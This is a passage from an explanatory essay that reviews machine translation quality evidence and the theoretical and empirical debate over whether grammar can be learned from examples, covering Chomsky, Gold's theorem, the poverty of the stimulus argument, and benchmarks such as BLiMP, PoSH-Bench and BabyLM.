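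For most pairs, professional annotators marked where each error occurred, labeled it minor or major, and then gave the translation an overall score. For English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese translation, they used a more detailed scheme that also classified errors by type. The organizers had human translations judged alongside the machine ones, and put systems whose scores did not reliably differ in the same cluster. The human translation was in the top cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, annotators rated at least one machine system above it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 14 pairs.

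If human scores are the standard, Bar-Hillel's "never" is false for those nine pairs. But the machines were compared with only one human translation of each text, which may not be the best a professional could produce. The scores are also noisy. In Tencent's Hunyuan team's *Hy-MT3* (2026), ten annotators with degrees or training in English scored the same 651 translations between English and Chinese out of 100. The ten scores for a single translation typically had a standard deviation of about 16 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports low agreement between annotators, with large differences between languages and kinds of text. This noise makes differences harder to find but gives machines no obvious advantage. Errors that annotators tend to overlook are more worrying, and a mistranslated "pen" in an otherwise fluent paragraph might be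 one of them.

Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, wrote that a good translator of novels needs imagination, creative ability and some knowledge of the author's life and culture. Time's *Science* page reported that he had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature. Yet at WMT in 2025, Kocmi and colleagues found literary texts the easiest to translate and speech the hardest, probably because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts. This result doesn't show that machines can translate difficult literature. The English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organizers had too little fiction to select the most difficult passages, as they had done for news and speech.

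Machine translation systems still get sentences like Bar-Hillel's wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most current systems mistranslate. One of them is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Holders of a men's record are men, so a translator needs a different word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses as women, while a human translator got it right. The sentence is no more complicated than Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, and it depends on a fact that is at least as familiar.

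Each example comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy, such as not using *sestra* for these nurses, and another AI checks each translation against them. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it, so the results don't measure how often ordinary translations go wrong. On 911 selected examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules about 42% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third of the time, and Google Translate about 2%.

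Zouhar and colleagues also gave the rules to a group of models before they translated, which raised their average pass rate from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some of the rules contain the answer, for instance that *babka* means a pastry in this sentence, so the increase overstates the models' prior knowledge. But a model that is told the nurses are men can easily produce a Czech word for them, and any of these models could presumably have answered a question about who competes in men's races. Without the rules, they didn't apply that knowledge when translating. Asking the models to write their own rules first raised the pass rate to only 12.9%.

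People overlook such errors too. When bilingual annotators scored a sample of the translations without the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77, even though the contributors had chosen the sentences to make machines fail. When they scored the sample again with the rules, they gave the human translations 91 and Gemini's 68. Some of the machines' success at WMT may therefore come from mistakes that nobody spotted. The finding also weakens Bar-Hillel's argument that a machine needs a human checker as long as it sometimes fails. Human translators sometimes fail too, which is why publishers employ editors, and a checker may well miss a mistake in a fluent translation unless they are looking for it.

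The gap in translation quality between widely and less widely used languages has narrowed considerably, at least for the best models. The Hunyuan team used AI judges to score translations out of 100, both between English and 31 other well-supported languages and between English and 64 languages with less text available. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 on both sets. Microsoft Translator scored 89 on the first set and 79 on the second, while the team's own previous model, which covered only 38 languages, scored 92 and 68. Its successor, which covers 102, scored 93 on the second set, so the older model's training data accounted for much of its weakness.

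These scores may be unreliable. One of the two judges was a DeepSeek model, which also ranked first overall when allowed to reason before translating. Zouhar and colleagues found that five of the six AI judges they tested favoured their own translations. In the 2025 competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Different automatic methods can also give very different scores. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 by one method and 72 by another.

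By both methods, many weaker models do badly on Tibetan and its neighbours. Gemma 4, a model from Google that anyone can download, scored above 90 by either method for English and the well-supported languages, and between 50 and 56 for this group when it answered without reasoning first. Smaller languages remain a harder test. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the 2026 competition would add translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and the Hunyuan team left exactly these three out of its WMT26 score. Speakers of such languages have the same everyday knowledge of things like playpens as other people, but they have written far less text for a model to learn from.

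Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs to know how big a playpen is, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to put such facts into a machine before it could handle language. The idea of a machine that learned for itself already existed in rudimentary form in the early 1950s, yet when he argued against the encyclopedia, he considered only knowledge that people would supply. Language models learned grammar and many facts from the same text, because knowing what fits into what makes the next word easier to predict. If a model has already been trained on billions of words, even Weaver's N words on either side of "pen" may be enough to show which meaning is intended.

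## The theoretical case against learning grammar from examples

To talk about the world, a program needs grammar as well as facts such as the size of a playpen. From the 1950s on, linguists and mathematicians produced several arguments that nobody could learn a grammar from example sentences alone. If these arguments are right, a language model shouldn't work, because it starts with no grammar and learns only from examples. The mathematics in some of the arguments is sound, but each depends on an assumption about how the learner works or what counts as learning.

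### Colorless green ideas

In his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*, Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers hear the first as a sentence and the second as a list. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation. Any statistical model would then rule out both as equally "remote" from English. Since people can tell them apart, he concluded that grammar is not a matter of probability.

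*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, Lillian Lee's short history of the field, attributes the turn away from learning from data to Chomsky's claim, some negative results about machine learning, and the weakness of the computers of the time. Researchers instead had experts write knowledge into programs by hand, which led to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The argument wrongly assumes that strings that have never occurred must be equally improbable. Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this follows only if a model estimates a string's probability by counting how often it has occurred, so that every new string gets zero. Statisticians avoid this with smoothing, which reserves some probability for events that haven't happened yet. I. J. Good had published one of the earliest smoothing methods in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing.

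A model also needs some reason to prefer one new string to another. Pereira's model gets this by sorting words into 16 classes. It estimates the probability that word y follows word x as

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x),

where c stands for a class. Nobody tells the program what the classes are. It adjusts the probabilities until they fit a collection of newspaper text as well as possible. Suppose the newspapers never print "green ideas" but often print "green" before other plural nouns. If "ideas" belongs to the same class as those nouns, "green ideas" gets a reasonable probability too. The classes also make learning easier. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 100 million possible pairs, but the model needs only about 2 × 16 × 10,000 = 320,000 numbers, so it has far more evidence for each one.

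Pereira's model made Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. The ratio depends on the model. The linguist Jon Sprouse and his colleagues report a ratio of only about 38 when they counted three-word sequences. Either ratio refutes the claim that a statistical model must treat the two strings alike.

Chomsky was right that probability and grammaticality are different. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, recounts Chomsky's complaint that "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons that have nothing to do with language. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a clearer example. The language model GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.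 A probability cutoff therefore can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Comparing two versions of the same message works much better. Suppose speakers garble one sentence in a hundred, and a given sentence can be garbled in ten equally likely ways. Each garbled version is then about a thousand times less probable than the correct one, whether the message is common or rare. This is roughly how Hu and colleagues justify testing a model's grammar with pairs of sentences that differ by a single error.

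Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, reads Chomsky more charitably. On this reading, Chomsky was arguing against a theory in which people learn only the sentences they have heard, and his point was that a learner needs some way to go beyond them. That point is correct, and Pereira's word classes are one such way.

### A billion parameters in a childhood

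In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) argued against one kind of statistical model, which chooses each word based on the k words before it. Such models were a serious proposal at the time. One that used the previous four words had produced "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms", which is nearly English.

But k has to be large. Miller and Chomsky's example starts "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and continues for another six words before the verb "are". The verb is plural because "people" is, so the model has to look back 15 words. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵ sequences of that length. Miller and Chomsky made the task easier by replacing words with grammatical categories and allowing about four possible categories at each point. That still left 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, values to learn. They wrote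 that nobody could seriously propose that a child learns that many values "in a childhood lasting only 10⁸ seconds", which is a little over three years. The child would have to learn ten values a second, day and night, and would need to hear each sequence several times to get a reliable estimate.

This is a good argument against a table with a separate entry for every sequence. In such a table, an example containing "people who called" does nothing to improve the entries for "people who phoned". A neural network may have even more parameters, but each prediction error adjusts weights that the network also uses for other sentences, so what it learns about one sequence carries over to similar ones. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine how many examples the network needs. Pereira explains that in learning theory, the relevant measure is how many distinctions a kind of model can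 draw between samples, and that counting parameters can be misleading even when fitting a curve to points.

Miller and Chomsky also argued that a model of this kind can't be a grammar for any value of k, because it can't reject some ungrammatical sequences longer than k words. But they conceded that people also have limited memories and make grammatical mistakes, and they thought a model of a speaker should share those limitations rather than be perfect.

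### Gold's theorem

The most formidable argument is a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) quotes a psychologist who said that it had a "chilling effect" on his field. The theorem concerns a learner who hears correct sentences but is never told which sentences are incorrect. Many researchers think that children are in this position, since parents rarely correct their grammar and children tend to ignore the corrections they do get. A child who wrongly decided that English also allows "Kicked Mary the boy" would never hear a sentence that proved otherwise.

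Gold treats a language as a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the language, in any order and with any amount of repetition, in which every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, for every such sequence, its guesses are all correct from some point on. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in it.

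Consider languages whose only letter is *a*:

- Lₙ = {a, aa, …, aⁿ}, for every whole number n
- L∞ = {a, aa, aaa, …}, which contains every string of a's

The finite languages are easy to learn on their own. The learner guesses Lₙ, where n is the length of the longest string so far. But this learner will never settle on L∞, because it will keep moving to a larger finite language. A learner that always guesses L∞ has the opposite problem. Gold showed that no strategy can handle all of these languages:

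1. Suppose that some learner can identify all of them.
2. Give it "a" over and over. If this went on forever, it would be a legitimate sequence for L₁, so the learner must eventually guess L₁.
3. Once it does, give it "aa" over and over. The whole sequence so far is now the start of a legitimate sequence for L₂, so the learner must eventually guess L₂.
4. Then switch to "aaa" until it guesses L₃, and continue in the same way forever.
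5. The complete sequence contains every string of a's and nothing else, so it is a legitimate sequence for L∞.
6. But the learner has guessed L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without end, so it never settles on L∞. This contradicts step 1.

Many people took this as support for inborn knowledge of grammar. They reasoned that since children learn their language, and no learner could do so if every language were possible, children must be choosing from a restricted set. Johnson shows that both supporters and critics often misunderstood the theorem. It doesn't depend on complicated grammar, as some thought, since it applies even to strings of a's, which have hardly any grammar. Nor does it make particular languages unlearnable, as others thought. Any single language is trivial to learn in Gold's sense, because a learner that always guesses English will learn English. Giving the learner a better memory or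 more sensible habits doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible learner. The problem arises when the possible languages include an endless series, each inside the next, together with one that contains them all.

The result also depends on what Gold demanded of the learner. The learner is never told which strings are not in the language. If it were, it could guess L∞ until it found out that, say, "aaaa" was wrong. It must also cope with every possible order of strings, including the one in the proof, in which each longer string is held back until the learner has made the wrong guess, though parents don't choose their sentences this way. And it must get exactly the right language, including strings that nobody would ever say.

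### When sentences come with probabilities

In 1969 J. J. Horning, at Stanford, got a positive result by assuming that each sentence is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution. The learner can then treat the absence of a sentence as evidence. Suppose that speakers of L∞ say aⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Half of their strings are "a", a quarter are "aa", and so on, so seven-eighths have three letters or fewer. Under L∞, the probability that a learner hears 100 strings and none is longer than "aaa" is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million.

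A learner can combine this evidence with a preference for simple grammars. "Any number of a's" might be 10 bits shorter to write down than "up to three a's", so the learner might initially consider it 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. If speakers of L₃ use the three short strings in the same proportions as speakers of L∞, the 100 strings are (8/7)¹⁰⁰, or about 630,000, times as probable under L₃. The learner now prefers L₃ by about 600 to one. An unlucky sample could still mislead it, but that becomes less likely as it hears more strings.

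Real sentences aren't independent of each other, though. What someone says next depends on what they have just said, and a journal article may depend on an earlier one. Chater and Vitányi therefore dropped Horning's assumption in *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007). They required only that some computer program, with coin flips as input, could generate the language with the right probabilities. Their ideal learner considers every program that could have produced what it has heard, gives each program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, and uses the weighted programs to predict what comes next.

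Call the true probabilities μ, the learner's probabilities λ, and the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities K(μ). That program is among those that the learner considers, so for any text x

λ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

In other words, however long the text is, the learner needs on average at most K(μ) more bits to encode it than a perfect predictor would. This limits overgeneralization, the error that Gold's learner couldn't recover from. Suppose that at some word the learner gives 10% of its probability to continuations that the grammar forbids. That leaves only 90% for the permitted ones, so the learner needs at least log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, extra bits on average to encode that word. If K(μ) were a million bits, the learner would be expected to make a mistake this large at no more than about 6.6 million words, even in an endless text. Its average rate of overgeneralization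 must therefore fall toward zero.

None of this contradicts Gold's theorem, because Chater and Vitányi's learner doesn't have to identify the language exactly. The learner might always be wrong about some ten-billion-word sentence, but it will be right about nearly everything anyone is likely to say. This seems a better description of knowing a language than exact identification, since two native speakers probably disagree about some sentences.

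Chater and Vitányi's proof shows that correct sentences contain enough information to learn a language, so the lack of corrections is not a logical barrier. They are careful to note its limits. Computers can only approximate the ideal learner's calculation, and the proof assumes unlimited text with no grammatical mistakes. It doesn't show that a child, or any practical program, could learn a language from the amount of speech that a child hears.

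### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument against learning grammar from examples concerns particular rules. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz set it out in 2002 in order to criticize it, and Hao reproduces their version. In slightly simpler words, it is:

1. Children learn their first language either from the data they hear or with the help of inborn knowledge.
2. If they learn it from data, they can't learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence.
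3. They do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. So they don't learn their language from data.
5. So they learn it with the help of inborn knowledge.

The standard example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn "They will be paid" into "Will they be paid?" by moving the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "will" or "is", to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could arrive at either of two rules:

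- Move the first auxiliary.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

Both rules give the right result for short sentences, but they give different results for "The subjects who will act as controls will be paid", which Hao takes from Chomsky. Moving the first auxiliary produces the incorrect "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?", while moving the main one produces the correct "Will the subjects who will act as controls be paid?" The first rule looks simpler, since a child could apply it by going through the words from left to right. The second requires the child to recognize "the subjects who will act as controls" as a single phrase. Yet children consistently follow the second rule from about age four and a half, according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). If they hardly ever hear questions that show which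 rule is right, they must already expect grammar to depend on phrases rather than word order.

Pullum and Scholz challenged step 3, arguing that linguists had asserted that the evidence was missing without showing it. Pullum had already looked for sentences that would provide it in 1996 and, as Pereira reports, found them with significant frequency. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied in 2002 that fewer than 0.1% of sentences in speech addressed to children provided the evidence. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues put the figure at 0.22% in their own study.

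These percentages are small, but children hear a lot of sentences. Yang and colleagues give a rough range of 10 to 50 million words for children aged three to five. At five words per sentence, ten million words would be two million sentences, and 0.1% of that is 2,000. Even at a tenth of that rate, the child would hear about 200 useful examples. Whether that is enough depends on the learner.

Step 2 is also doubtful if "crucial evidence" means examples of the construction in question. A child can learn from countless other sentences that "the subjects who will act as controls" behaves like "they". A child who knows this can model the long question on "Will they be paid?" without ever having heard another long question of that kind. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) made this case more rigorously. They argued that an ideal learner with general-purpose abilities could work out from typical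 speech to children that sentences consist of phrases within phrases, without knowing this innately.

Other rules look harder to learn because they only forbid things. English allows "Who do you think will win?" but not "Who do you think that will win?", even though "Who do you think that Sarah will hire?" is fine. A well-known textbook by Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin argues that such a constraint must be innate because it rules sentences out. Chater and Vitányi disagree, because a learner without the constraint would keep expecting "will" after "Who do you think that" and would keep being wrong. Similarly, a child who has heard "went" thousands of times and never heard an adult say "goed" can reasonably conclude that "goed" isn't a word. It is still an open question how much speech a child would need to hear to learn the subtler constraints this way.

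Hao's main objection is to step 1, which treats learning from data and inborn knowledge as alternatives. Every learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data. A neural network gets one from its structure, and perhaps also from the random values of its weights before training. Children must learn a great deal from data whatever they are born with, since a baby born in Tokyo can grow up speaking Swahili. Pereira accepts that learners need restrictions but objects to the claim that only a mechanism specific to language could supply them.

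This leaves room for inborn knowledge of grammar, but the case for it has to come from evidence about children. Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003), in *What infants know about syntax but couldn't have learned*, defended the idea but acknowledged that it came from a logical argument. They looked for evidence in 18-month-olds, who have heard much less speech than the four-year-olds in the question studies. If a child knows a rule before hearing anything that could have taught it, that is much better evidence than the claim that nobody could learn it.

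### Machines and children

One program that learns the grammar is enough to refute the claim that no statistical learner can, but even a perfect language model might not refute the claim that children don't learn it this way, which is about human development. Hao gives a good reason for distinguishing these claims. A learner has to choose between moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one only if it makes questions by rearranging statements. A language model predicts the next word, so it may never face that choice. If it gets the question right, that shows a machine can do without the rule, but reveals little about how a child learns it.

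To find out how children learn grammar, researchers have to compare what children know at each age with what they have heard, and test whether a machine given the same input learns as quickly and makes similar mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that neural networks trained on 10 million words did better than chance on several of the classic examples but then improved more slowly than children do. Such results bear on Steven Piantadosi's 2023 claim that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language.

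These arguments matter much less for whether machines can acquire grammar. A language model's designers can give it any inductive bias that works, and they don't have to limit its training data to what a child hears. Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of five. A model trained on a trillion words gets at least 10,000 times as many, so it could learn far less efficiently than a child and still end up with excellent grammar.

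## What trained models show about learning grammar

Researchers have to measure how much grammar a network learns from a given collection of text, because a proof about an ideal learner can't show this. They train networks on text of known size and origin, then test them on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn. Networks trained on about as many words as a young child hears learn a fair amount of grammar, though less than the child does. The best current models, trained on far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime, pass nearly all of the same tests.

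### Pairs of sentences

Researchers prefer to test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the successive words of each sentence. The model passes if the correct sentence gets the higher result, so guessing would score 50%. Researchers prefer this method to asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model with excellent grammar could fail that test if it had never come across the word "grammatical".

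Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg published an influential early study of this kind in 2016. They tested whether LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and keep a running memory, could make verbs agree with their subjects. Agreement is a useful test because other nouns can come between the subject and the verb. In "The keys to the old cabinet are rusty", a model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "is".

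BLiMP, a benchmark from 2020, extended the method to 67 kinds of contrast, with 1,000 pairs of each. Its designers generated the pairs from templates and kept only contrasts on which people largely agreed. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that individual raters chose the official answer for a little under 90% of pairs, and that their pooled judgments matched it for 96%. A perfect score would therefore be higher than a typical person's.

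The two sentences being compared have to match in meaning, because a model may prefer an ungrammatical sentence if its message is more common, as GPT-2 did with "The moon emerge". Evelina Leivada and her colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison can't have the same kind of knowledge.

Hu and colleagues tested their defence of the method on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences instead of pairing them, a random correct sentence outscored a random incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and common words. With matched pairs, the correct sentence scored higher about 80% of the time, which is only a modest improvement. Human ratings support the method better. The more a model's probabilities differed within a pair, the more people's ratings of the two sentences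 tended to differ.

### A young child's share of words

BLiMP covers grammar in general, but the poverty of the stimulus argument rests on a few constructions for which children supposedly hear too little evidence. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test these. It has 4,500 pairs covering four phenomena:

- Yes/no questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
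- Islands, which are phrases that a question word can't move out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Reflexives: "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself."
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?" (English speakers can say "Who do you want to laugh?", but they can't shorten it.)

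Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the amount young children hear, and also on 100 million. In the three smaller datasets, about three-quarters of the text was conversation of some kind, including talk with children and film subtitles. The rest was mostly simple stories, older books and easy encyclopedia articles.

They also tested whether a model needs to see examples of a construction to learn it. A program searched for and deleted sentences that directly showed the right rule for questions or reflexives, which together made up less than 0.3% of the sentences in the text. They then checked 1,000 of the remaining candidates for each construction by hand, and found that the program had missed only six reflexives and no questions.

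They compared transformers (the type of network behind GPT-2 and current chatbots), LSTMs and a 5-gram model. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, and is the kind of model that Miller and Chomsky attacked. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right. Only the 10- and 50-million-word models were trained without the deleted sentences. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, perhaps seven billion words.

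| | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Reflexives | 45.3 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

The transformers trained on only 10 million words, with no direct evidence, did better than chance on all four phenomena. Restoring the deleted sentences made no consistent difference, and at 10 million words it lowered the average slightly, from 63.6% to 60.3%. The models learned what they did mostly from other kinds of sentence, which critics of the poverty of the stimulus argument had said a child could do.

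But some of these scores are less impressive than they look. The 5-gram model can't represent a phrase such as "the man who did read the book" as a unit, yet it beat the transformer on questions and matched it on "wanna", so familiar word combinations may be enough to get many of these pairs right. The results for islands and reflexives are more convincing, because the 5-gram model did worse on them and the transformers improved with more text. Even there, the learning was uneven. At 10 million words, the transformers got 94% of the pairs right for one type of island but only 37% for another.

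Children improve faster than the models. In the older experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, children under about four and a half formed 38% of the questions correctly, and those between that age and six formed 80%. For reflexives, accuracy rose from 58% at age four to 89% at six. The children had to say the sentences or act them out, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. But the trends are very different, since the transformers' scores on questions did not rise between 10 and 100 million words.

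If children start with an expectation that sentences consist of phrases, giving a model a similar expectation might help. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with models trained on 10 million words. One trained the transformer to link words according to each sentence's grammatical structure, another trained it on nested brackets before any English, and a third made it focus on recent words early in training. Some of these changes improved scores on general grammar tests, but none helped consistently on PoSH-Bench, though the first did help with questions and reflexives. These results don't rule out that some other built-in expectation would do much better.

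Training on far more text helped a great deal. GPT-2 scored 95% on islands and 79% on questions, although it failed on "wanna", which people rarely write. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine subtypes in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which sentence in each pair was grammatical instead of measuring its probabilities, and its training data probably included linguistics papers about sentences like these. Still, it got nearly all of 4,500 newly generated pairs right, which is hard to explain unless it had learned the patterns.

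### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the annual BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best model they can on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The organizers want to make training cheaper as well as to learn about children. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, GPT-BERT has the best scores on BLiMP, 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks using the words on either side. A GPT-2 model that only predicted the next word scored 75% with 100 million words. GPT-BERT scored only five points higher with ten times as much text, so much of what these models learn comes from the first 10 million words.

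Bazin and colleagues doubt that such models have much bearing on how children learn, partly because the models are trained on the same text repeatedly. Most of the models they reviewed made between three and ten passes through their training text. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, while a child hears each conversation once. The organizers replied that people can remember what they have heard and learn from it again. That is true, but a child is unlikely to remember an entire year of speech word for word. Since 2025 the rules have limited entrants to ten passes.

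The training text is also unlike what children hear. Entrants could choose their own, and only about 19% of the 2024 winner's text was transcribed speech. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used no speech addressed to children. The choice of text seems to have made surprisingly little difference. When other researchers trained models on 4.3 million words of either Wikipedia or conversation with children, both got the same overall score on BLiMP.

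Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn differently from children, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what it hears. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. Nobody knows how well a child would learn from encyclopedia articles read aloud. As Bazin and colleagues acknowledge, children in some communities, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

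Their main conclusion is better supported. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer has consistently matched people on these tests, so the BabyLM results don't refute the poverty of the stimulus argument. They also don't show that a learner needs inborn grammar, because a better network might succeed where these failed.

Chatbots don't help close this gap, because they learn from far more text. Hu and colleagues note that Meta's Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, learned from 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is more than 200,000 times the 50 million words that a child might hear by the age of five.

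### Impossible languages

Chomsky and his co-authors made a different argument in their 2023 essay. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn both kinds of language equally easily. An impossible language breaks rules that all human languages supposedly follow. For example, it might put a verb's ending four words after the verb. If models learn such languages as easily as English, they lack whatever steers children toward human languages.

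In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by altering English text and training five small GPT-2 models on each version. In some versions they put the words of every sentence in random order, or in a fixed scrambled order that depended on the sentence's length. In others they reversed the sentences, or moved the marker for a singular or plural verb four words to the right. They measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, so a lower score is better.

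English was consistently the easiest, but sometimes by very little. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a similar experiment with GPT-2, perplexity was 84% higher for random order than for ordinary English, 58% higher for the fixed scrambles, and only 1% higher for full reversal.

Reversing a sentence neither adds nor destroys information, so with enough text, an ideal predictor would need the same number of bits for backward English as for forward English. The same is true of the fixed scrambles once the predictor has learned them. Random shuffling, however, can add up to log₂(10!) ≈ 22 bits to a sentence of ten different words, because the words have 10! ≈ 3.6 million possible orders, and no learner could predict those extra bits. GPT-2's trouble with random order is therefore partly unavoidable, which makes its trouble with the fixed scrambles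 more interesting.

Kallini and colleagues attribute GPT-2's preference for English to an inductive bias toward text in which nearby words help predict each other. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) reviews later experiments, in which the hardest languages were again those that disrupt these local patterns. Chomsky had a different bias in mind, one that concerns phrases. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that the fixed scrambles are hard simply because they require a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length. They think the languages that matter are those GPT-2 learned almost as well as English, and that these support Chomsky.

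The finding of Kallini and colleagues may also depend on their choice of English. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 models on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It was easier than its fully reversed version in only two of the nine languages. Differences between real languages were also larger than those between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other seven. The researchers acknowledge that their training settings differed from those of Kallini and colleagues and might have affected the results. If so, the original finding may be just as sensitive to training settings.

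Some changes to word order affect larger models even less. Jia and colleagues further trained versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters. For partly reversed sentences, the extra perplexity fell from 5.5% in the smallest model to 2.9% in the largest. For the fixed scrambles it fell from 22% to 17%, but for random order it rose from 34% to 39%. One would expect this pattern if larger models come closer to the ideal predictor. These models had already learned ordinary language, though, so they were partly learning to unscramble it, which is easier than learning an impossible language from scratch.

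Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is therefore false for some impossible languages and nearly true for others. The evidence about people is also narrower than his claim suggests. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), it consists mainly of findings that activity in the brain's language areas gradually decreases when people process impossible structures. Even if a model could learn backward English as easily as ordinary English, it would still have learned ordinary English.

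### What the models refute

In 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. The models learn the structure of language from text, with no grammar built in, so he saw little left for inborn grammar to explain.

Roni Katzir, one of his critics, replied that the difference between an unlikely sentence and an ungrammatical one is "entirely foreign" to language models, which makes them poor theories of what speakers know. Minimal pairs answer part of this objection, because they show that grammar affects a model's probabilities even when meaning stays nearly the same. But a low probability alone doesn't show whether a sentence is ungrammatical or just odd. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, who also disagreed with him, stressed that children learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than the models do. They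 compared language models to aeroplanes, which fly very well but reveal little about how birds fly.

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir looked for constructions that models fail to learn. They chose parasitic gaps, as in "Which article did you file without reading?", where "which article" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Their test sentences were much harder, such as "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon." After "annoy", GPT-2 should give "soon" a higher probability than "you", because "who" is already the object of "annoy". It did so in only 5.6% of cases, though in 69% "who" at least shifted the probabilities in the right direction.

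Many English speakers would probably stumble over that sentence too, because "John's talking" is easily misread as "John is talking". Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, removed sentences with this ambiguity, and GPT-2's score on the stricter criterion rose only to 7%. They then wrote clearer sentences, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", and the score rose to 60%, though that was only six of ten sentences. The original failure is some evidence about GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but much weaker evidence about what networks can learn in principle.

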